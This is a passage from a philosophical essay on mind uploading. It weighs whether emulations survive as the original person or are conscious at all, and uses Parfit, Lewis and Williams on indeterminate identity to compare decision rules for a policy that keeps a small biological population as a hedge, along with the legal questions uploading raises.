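Chalmers describes a case in which people preserve a brain, upload it repeatedly with better and better scanners, and finally reactivate it. Someone who thinks that uploading kills would count only the reactivated person as the original. Keeping the brain would be an excellent safeguard, but it requires a scanner that leaves the brain whole, and current methods cut it into thin slices. Revival is also speculative. Even biostasis practitioners thought, on average, that conventional cell repair would probably never achieve it.

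The third row depends on a theory of identity. Chalmers also considers rebuilding a person from records, which an optimist would regard as waking them from a long coma. He has uploads in mind, but the same reasoning would apply to a biological brain built from a scan. People who lost consciousness by uploading might get it back this way if psychological continuity is enough for survival, but if survival requires the original brain, the result would be another new person. A society unsure which theory is right would have good reason to keep every scan, which is far cheaper than keeping a brain.

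If later evidence showed that uploading is death, the protected population could not bring back the people who had already uploaded. But its members could refuse to upload, keep their way of life, and grow into a large civilisation again over several centuries if they had enough land.

People could also make an irreversible mistake in response to the evidence. After the bad result in the example, there is still a 57% chance that emulations are conscious, so switching them all off would probably kill everyone who had uploaded, along with all their copies. Stopping new destructive uploads while keeping the existing emulations running would be much safer. Like any moratorium, it would still lead to some deaths if the alarm was false.

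### Who would judge the evidence

By the time the evidence arrived, emulations might be the great majority. If they were found to feel nothing, they could lose their property, their votes and their protection from deletion. They would reject the finding just as firmly whether it was true or false, so the size of their majority would not indicate which it was. If most of them were copies of a few hundred people, as Hanson expects, there might be only a few hundred separate opinions behind a billion votes.

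Biological humans would not be impartial either, since they could inherit whatever the emulations lost. Many would also have parents or friends who had uploaded. Chalmers predicts that familiarity will end most doubts about partial uploads, and he compares calling them zombies to calling people of another ethnicity or gender zombies. That attitude will protect emulations from a terrible injustice if they are conscious, but few scientists will want to build a career on arguing that they aren't, even if it's true.

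The emulations might be better than biological humans at solving the problem. Agar allows that vastly more intelligent minds could answer questions about consciousness that have puzzled philosophers since ancient Greece, although people would have to decide about uploading before such minds existed. An argument's merit doesn't depend on who produces it, so biological philosophers could accept one from the emulations if they could follow it. If it was too difficult, they would have to trust the emulations, whose confidence that they were conscious would not prove that they were.

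A society could reduce these problems by settling the rules before anyone uploaded, when nobody yet had an emulation's interests to defend. Scientists could agree on the tests, the predictions and the results that would count as failure, as the two groups of theorists did before the experiment that Ferrante and colleagues report. Neutral teams could then run the tests. This would make it harder for either side to change the criteria after seeing the results, but the theorists had also agreed on their criteria in advance and still interpreted the results differently.

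The two groups would not always need to agree. Biological humans could judge the evidence for themselves when deciding whether to upload, and emulations could do the same when deciding whether to go on running. Laws would have to stop either group from imposing its conclusion on the other. Biological humans would also need their own scientists and laboratories, because otherwise nearly everything they knew about emulations would come from emulations.

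## Whether the hedge helps if there is no fact of the matter

If nothing settles whether an uploaded person survived, the hedge has no option value on that question, because even an independent laboratory could not discover the answer. Its insurance value is puzzling too. People insure a house against a fire that will either happen or not, but here neither "uploading was survival" nor "uploading was death" would be plainly true.

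### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams uses a promise to illustrate the difference between not knowing a fact and there being no fact to know. You may have promised Mary your vote in an election, and you now prefer Fred. In one version, you have forgotten what you said, and a recording would settle the matter. In the other, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were drunk enough that it is unclear whether you could commit yourself to anything. A recording wouldn't help, because you already have all the facts and they don't determine whether you promised.

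In the equivalent case for uploading, people know exactly how the scan works and what the emulation remembers and experiences, but they still cannot say whether it is the person who was scanned.

Some patches of colour are clearly red, others are clearly orange, and any exact line between them is arbitrary. A common way to describe such cases is to say that "red" has many admissible readings, each of which draws the line somewhere and gets the clear cases right. A statement is determinately true if it is true on every admissible reading, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others. If it is indeterminate whether someone survives uploading, then they survive on some admissible readings of "same person" and die on others. On all of these readings, we survive a night's sleep and don't survive cremation.

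Epistemicists think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot discover. If they are right, what looks like indeterminacy is ignorance, and the earlier calculations with a probability of death still apply. Disagreement among philosophers about uploading also doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter, because some of them could be wrong.

### Parfit's spectra and the empty question

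In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that personal identity can be indeterminate by imagining several series of operations. In the Physical Spectrum, surgeons replace some of a patient's cells with exact duplicates, from very few in the mildest cases to all of them in the most extreme. Whoever wakes up always has the patient's memories and character. In the Psychological Spectrum, the patient keeps his body while a surgeon replaces more and more of his memories and character with Napoleon's. The Combined Spectrum changes his body and his psychology together. In the mildest cases, the patient wakes up almost unaltered. In the most extreme, nothing of him is left, and the surgeons have built a replica of Greta Garbo at thirty.

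The patient can be said to survive every operation in the Physical Spectrum on a psychological account of identity, and every operation in the Psychological Spectrum on a bodily account. Neither account allows this for the Combined Spectrum, which ends with a replica of Garbo who is not the patient on any account. So either replacing a few more cells and memories makes the difference between life and death at some point in the series, or there is no answer to whether the patient survives in some of the middle cases. Parfit could not believe in such a point, which nobody could ever locate because the people on either side of it would be almost exactly alike.

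Parfit compares the middle cases to a club that stops meeting. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who knows all this and still asks whether it is the same club isn't missing any information, because "the same club" and "a new club just like it" describe the same events. Parfit calls such a question empty, and he thinks "Will it be me?" can be empty too.

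The Combined Spectrum shows at most that some cases are indeterminate. An accurate emulation has all of the person's psychology and none of their cells, so it isn't in the middle of that series. To count uploading as indeterminate, we must also suppose that our concept of a person doesn't settle whether psychology or the body takes priority when one continues without the other. The spectrum doesn't prove this, but it is plausible, because that hardly ever happened while people were forming the concept.

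### What Parfit would tell someone deciding whether to upload

Parfit thinks that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character that connect in the right way with mine, whether or not that person is me. He doesn't mind whether an ordinary brain or a machine maintains the connection. On his view, a person considering uploading should therefore ask how much of their psychology would continue, rather than whether the upload would be them. If all of it would continue, uploading is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there is no fact about who wakes up.

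This advice would remove much of the reason for the hedge if the only doubt were about identity. But it does not settle whether emulations are conscious, and an emulation without experience would continue nothing Parfit cared about.

Many people find it hard to accept that there could be no fact about whether they would survive. According to an essay in Boston Review, it matters a great deal whether you survive teleportation, because if you don't, stepping into the machine is a covert form of suicide. Bernard Williams raised a related problem about fear in *The Self and the Future* (1970). Suppose I learn that someone will be in agony tomorrow and that it is indeterminate whether it will be me. Full terror seems too strong and mere sympathy too weak, but moderate fear doesn't fit either, because nobody will be in moderate pain. Parfit can answer that my concern should depend on how closely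 the sufferer is connected to me, though probably few people could make themselves feel that way.

Mark Johnston has objected that strange borderline cases give us little reason to stop caring about identity in ordinary ones. That seems right, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to upload, since uploading may be one of the strange cases. David Lewis argued, more constructively, that we don't have to choose between identity and psychological connection because, properly understood, they coincide.

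### Treating indeterminacy like a probability

Lewis thought of a person as a series of momentary stages with strong enough psychological connections between them. Any exact minimum strength is arbitrary, so different readings of "person" set it at different levels. If two stages are connected to degree 0.7, they belong to one person on every reading that sets the minimum at 0.7 or below. If the minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is 70% of the readings, so identity holds to the same degree as the connection.

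Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, asks what this implies for belief. He uses an example from Peter van Inwagen in which a man called Alpha enters a machine called the Cabinet, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Suppose Alpha's life before the Cabinet is worth *x* to him and Omega's life afterwards is worth *y* to whoever lives it. If psychological connection is what matters, and it holds to degree *k*, the prospect is worth *x* + *ky* to Alpha. If identity is what matters, and Alpha has confidence *m* that he is Omega, the prospect is worth

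*m*(*x* + *y*) + (1 − *m*)*x* = *x* + *my*.

Unless *y* is zero, the two results agree only if *m* = *k*. So anyone who wants to keep both Parfit's pattern of concern and the view that identity matters must treat the degree of survival like a probability of survival.

In the earlier worked example, universal uploading is worth 2 if uploading is survival and 0 if it is death. "None upload" is worth 1.1 either way, and the hedge, "1% stay", is worth 1.991 if uploading is survival and 1.001 if it is death. "Death" there meant that emulations have no experience, so using these numbers here assumes that it is indeterminate whether emulations are conscious. Many people would deny that this is possible, since even a very dim experience is an experience, but it is the case in which the most value is at stake. If *k* is the degree to which uploading counts as survival, universal uploading is worth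 2*k*, "none upload" 1.1, and the hedge 1.001 + 0.99*k*. The hedge is best whenever *k* is between 0.1 and about 0.99.

That range is very wide, which is fortunate, because it is hard to see how we would set a value for *k*. Lewis's theory gives a value when a process destroys part of a person's psychology. An accurate, conscious emulation keeps all of it, so on his theory *k* is 1 and uploading is determinately survival. If uploading is indeterminate because our concept of a person doesn't settle whether people go with their brains or their memories, we can't use the strength of the psychological connection to decide how much weight to give each reading.

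The rule also gives a strange answer when someone has two successors, as happens after non-destructive uploading or when an upload is immediately copied. Lewis would say that two people shared a body beforehand. Williams suggests that it is then indeterminate which of them the original was, with half the readings picking out each one. If the original treated this like a 50% probability, they would give up a party to benefit one successor only if the benefit was worth more than twice as much as the party. Parfit would say that the benefit need only be worth more than the party, because the original is fully connected to both successors. Williams concludes that anyone who wants to agree with Parfit here must fully believe "I am this one" and fully believe "I am that one", but reject "I am both". Different kinds of indeterminacy may therefore need different rules.

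### Acting on one reading

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, develops a rule for what is permissible that does not require weights. In his example, a broker offers a deal to Alpha, who is entirely selfish, before he enters the Cabinet. If Alpha gives up $100 he had meant to spend on a party, Omega will receive thousands.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
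| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Decline | 10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and declining would have −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, this rule permits any option that is best on at least one admissible reading, so Alpha may invest or decline. Williams adds that Alpha should pick arbitrarily, giving each option a probability equal to the share of readings that favour it.

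He reaches this view partly by ruling out two alternatives. If Alpha declined no matter how much Omega would gain, Alpha would be treating Omega as someone else. Accepting no matter how little Omega would gain would mean treating Omega as himself. Both policies assume an answer to whether Alpha and Omega are the same person, a question that supposedly has no answer.

Applied to uploading, the rule permits "all upload", which is best if uploading is survival, and "none upload", which is best if it is death. It forbids "1% stay", which is best on neither reading. Williams accepts this kind of result. If it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, his rule allows doctors to give either an expensive, excellent treatment or none. It forbids a cheap, mediocre treatment, although that might be a sensible compromise if there were a fact about whether the patient was alive and the doctors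 merely didn't know it.

This is a serious objection to the hedge, but the rule considers only which option comes first, and on the survival reading the hedge trails the best option by only 0.009. If a mixed population were worth even 0.01 more on that reading because it could better withstand ordinary disasters, the hedge would come first and the rule would allow it.

Ordinary ignorance also makes the hedge permissible. Suppose it is indeterminate whether a conscious emulation is the original person, and there is a 10% chance that emulations aren't conscious. On the reading where a conscious emulation is the original person, universal uploading has an expected value of 1.8, "none upload" 1.1 and the hedge 1.892. The hedge is permissible because it is best on that reading, and it would still be permissible if the chance that emulations aren't conscious were only 1%. Real societies would probably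 be in this position, since they would be unsure about consciousness whatever they concluded about identity.

The rule can go wrong over a series of choices. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the deal and return half the money. Accepting is best on the reading where Alpha is not Omega. But Alpha would then have lost $50 for nothing, which is worse on both readings than never investing. Williams therefore requires later choices to fit a reading that also supports the earlier ones. A government that bought land for a protected population, then sold it at a loss and urged everyone to upload, would violate this requirement.

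In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She holds that no rule of rationality is essentially about how a person's choices at different times fit together. If that is right, consistency would not require a generation that inherited the reserve to keep it, and the founders would have to rely on laws and promises.

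Adam Elga found a further problem with the rule. Alpha can take a few dollars now, worth 1 to him, and decide about the investment in five minutes. If he expects to choose at random then, waiting is worth 56 on one reading and −94 on the other. Waiting is not best on either reading, so the rule forbids him to accept free money. Williams prefers to repair the rule by assuming, on each reading, that Alpha will later do what is best on that reading. Waiting is then worth 101 on the first reading and −89 on the second, which makes it the best option on both. Without some such repair, the rule would also forbid healthy people to postpone uploading, even if they would enjoy their extra years in a body on either reading.

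### Setting a minimum, or minimizing regret

A more cautious rule would accept only policies with a tolerable result on every reading. If "tolerable" means a total of at least 1, "none upload" and "1% stay" both pass, and "all upload" fails. If the minimum is 1.05, only "none upload" passes. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case total also leads to "none upload", with 1.1 compared with 1.001 for "1% stay".

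The hedge does best under a rule that ranks policies by their largest shortfall from the best policy. Its shortfall is never more than 0.099, and the comparison requires no probabilities, so part of the earlier case for the hedge still holds.

| Rule | All upload | None upload | 1% stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the readings | Best if *k* is above about 0.99 | Best if *k* is below 0.1 | Best in between |
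| Best on some reading | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| At least 1 on every reading | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Best worst result | Rejected | Chosen | Rejected |
| Smallest possible regret | Rejected | Rejected | Chosen |

"Regret" needs a new meaning here, however. People regret a decision when they find out how it turned out, but if it is indeterminate whether uploading is death, there is no such fact to find out. The regret figure can still measure how much a policy gives up by the standards of each reading. A mixed policy is then less like insurance than like a settlement in which two parties with reasonable claims each get nearly everything they asked for.

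The settlement is much less attractive if the emulations are certainly conscious and only their identity is indeterminate. The readings then differ only over whether billions of people died. Suppose those deaths would count as a further loss of 2 if everyone uploaded. On the death reading, universal uploading is worth 0, the hedge 0.011 and "none upload" 1.1. The hedge's largest regret rises to 1.089, against 0.9 for "none upload". The compromise that minimizes the largest regret, at 0.495, would keep 55% of people biological rather than a small minority.

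### If the value of continuing is also indeterminate

The hedge's good result on the regret rule depends on *V*, the value of conscious humanity's survival, which was set at 1. There may be no fact about that number either. Williams gives the example of someone choosing between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts, who knows how much each would do for its cause. Following the philosopher John Broome, he suggests that there may be no fact about how much art is worth one more night of somebody sleeping rough. *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* extends his theory of indeterminacy to such conflicts. Weighing the continuation of a species against trillions of possible happy lives looks at least as hard as choosing between two charities.

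Suppose 0 and 1 are both admissible values for *V*. The hedge's largest regret is still 0.099, because the hedge secures *V* on every reading, whether *V* is 0 or 1. Universal uploading has a largest regret of 1.1 if *V* is 1 and 0.1 if *V* is 0. The hedge is therefore still better under the regret rule, but by only 0.001 when *V* is 0. The requirement of at least 1 on every reading is no longer useful, because no policy can meet it when *V* is 0.

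The result changes if *V* can be negative, as some negative utilitarians would say. If *V* is −1, a world in which everyone has uploaded and nobody feels anything scores 0, while the hedge scores −0.999. If the admissible values include −1 as well as 0 and 1, the hedge's largest regret becomes 0.999, and "none upload" wins with a largest regret of 0.9. This is odd, because someone who thought human survival was bad would not choose "none upload". The regret rule's result depends heavily on which extreme views count as admissible, and deciding that requires a judgement about values from outside the rule.

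### The person who has to choose

A society can hedge by having 99% of its members upload while the rest stay biological, but a person can't hedge by uploading partway. If Parfit is right about his spectra, someone who stops halfway through gradual replacement may have moved from a case where they clearly survive to one where it is unclear whether they do. Non-destructive uploading only postpones the question, since the original still grows old.

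The rules differ on what this person should do. Suppose, as in Agar's wager, that refusing is worth *a*, a successful upload's life is worth *c*, and death is worth nothing. If *c* is greater than *a*, uploading is best on the survival reading and refusing is best on the death reading, so the rule that permits whatever is best on some reading permits both. Someone who wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible should refuse. Someone who wants to minimize regret should compare the loss of *a* from uploading on the death reading with the loss of *c* − *a* from refusing on the survival reading, and upload if *c* is more than twice *a*. By that rule, someone with forty good years left who could gain a thousand would upload, but an ageless person whose life would improve by a quarter would not.

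If both choices are permissible, two people in the same position can choose differently without either making a mistake. As a single policy for society, "1% stay" is forbidden because it is best on no reading. But if 8 billion people each applied Williams's idea of choosing arbitrarily, and 1% of the admissible readings counted uploading as death, about 80 million would stay. Individual choices could therefore produce a mixed population even if nobody was entitled to aim for one. Real people wouldn't pick at random, though. They would follow their families and neighbours, and might all go the same way.

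If there is no fact about whether a patient survives uploading, a clinic would also be giving false comfort by saying "You have an 80% chance of waking up." The clinic could accurately say that someone with the patient's memories would wake up, and that no further fact would settle whether that person was the patient.

### What the law would have to decide

Williams points out that when it is vague whether someone is the same person as an earlier one, it can be indeterminate who has obligations and claims arising from past events. Courts would face this problem as soon as the first person was destructively uploaded.

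The emulation still owns the house if it is the original person, but the children inherit it under the will if the original is dead. A judge could divide the property between them, which would be partly wrong on either view but might be tolerable to everyone. Marriage is harder to divide. If a wife uploads, her husband is either still married or a widower, and a law that lets him marry someone else treats her as dead. Debts raise the same question, because if uploading cancelled them, people could upload to escape their mortgages. Voting depends less on identity, because a state could enfranchise emulations as new citizens, but they would then need an exemption from the minimum voting age.

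Indeterminacy could cause worse problems for contracts. We may accept great hardship to help other people, but we may not impose it on a stranger. Williams observes that if it is indeterminate whether a future person is me, it can be indeterminate whether I am making a heroic sacrifice or harming someone else. Suppose a father agrees that his emulation will do ten years of exhausting work to pay for his daughter's medical treatment. There may be no fact about whether he has sacrificed himself or sold another person's labour.

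Supporters of the hedge can reply that these problems are not a fault in their policy, because it was meant to make a verdict on uploading unnecessary. Humanity would continue whether or not uploading is death, and courts could settle disputes over houses and marriages as they arose. The law often settles practical questions without settling the deeper ones. Many countries let a court declare a missing person dead after some years, although nobody knows whether they are. When one company absorbs another, it usually takes over the debts, and no judge has to decide whether the old company survived. Legislators could likewise make debts follow the property, let the emulation keep both, and ask the couple to marry again if they wished to stay married.

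This is a good defence of the hedge as a policy for a species, but it is weaker as an account of how people would live under it, because the rules would not stay neutral for long. If emulations kept their houses, passports and pensions, people would grow up calling them by the original's name, and the survival reading would become the ordinary use of "person". If every upload led to a funeral and a reading of the will, the death reading would prevail. Under indeterminacy neither habit would be an error, but both would influence how many people uploaded and so how many stayed biological.

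A state that allows voluntary uploading must first decide whether a technician who destroys a healthy brain at its owner's request has killed someone. It could say no, and so accept that people survive uploading. It could also let adults consent to the procedure even if it kills them. That would avoid a verdict on survival, but in many countries it would require a far more permissive law on assisted death. Even then, consent could not settle the case of a dying child whose parents want to upload her.
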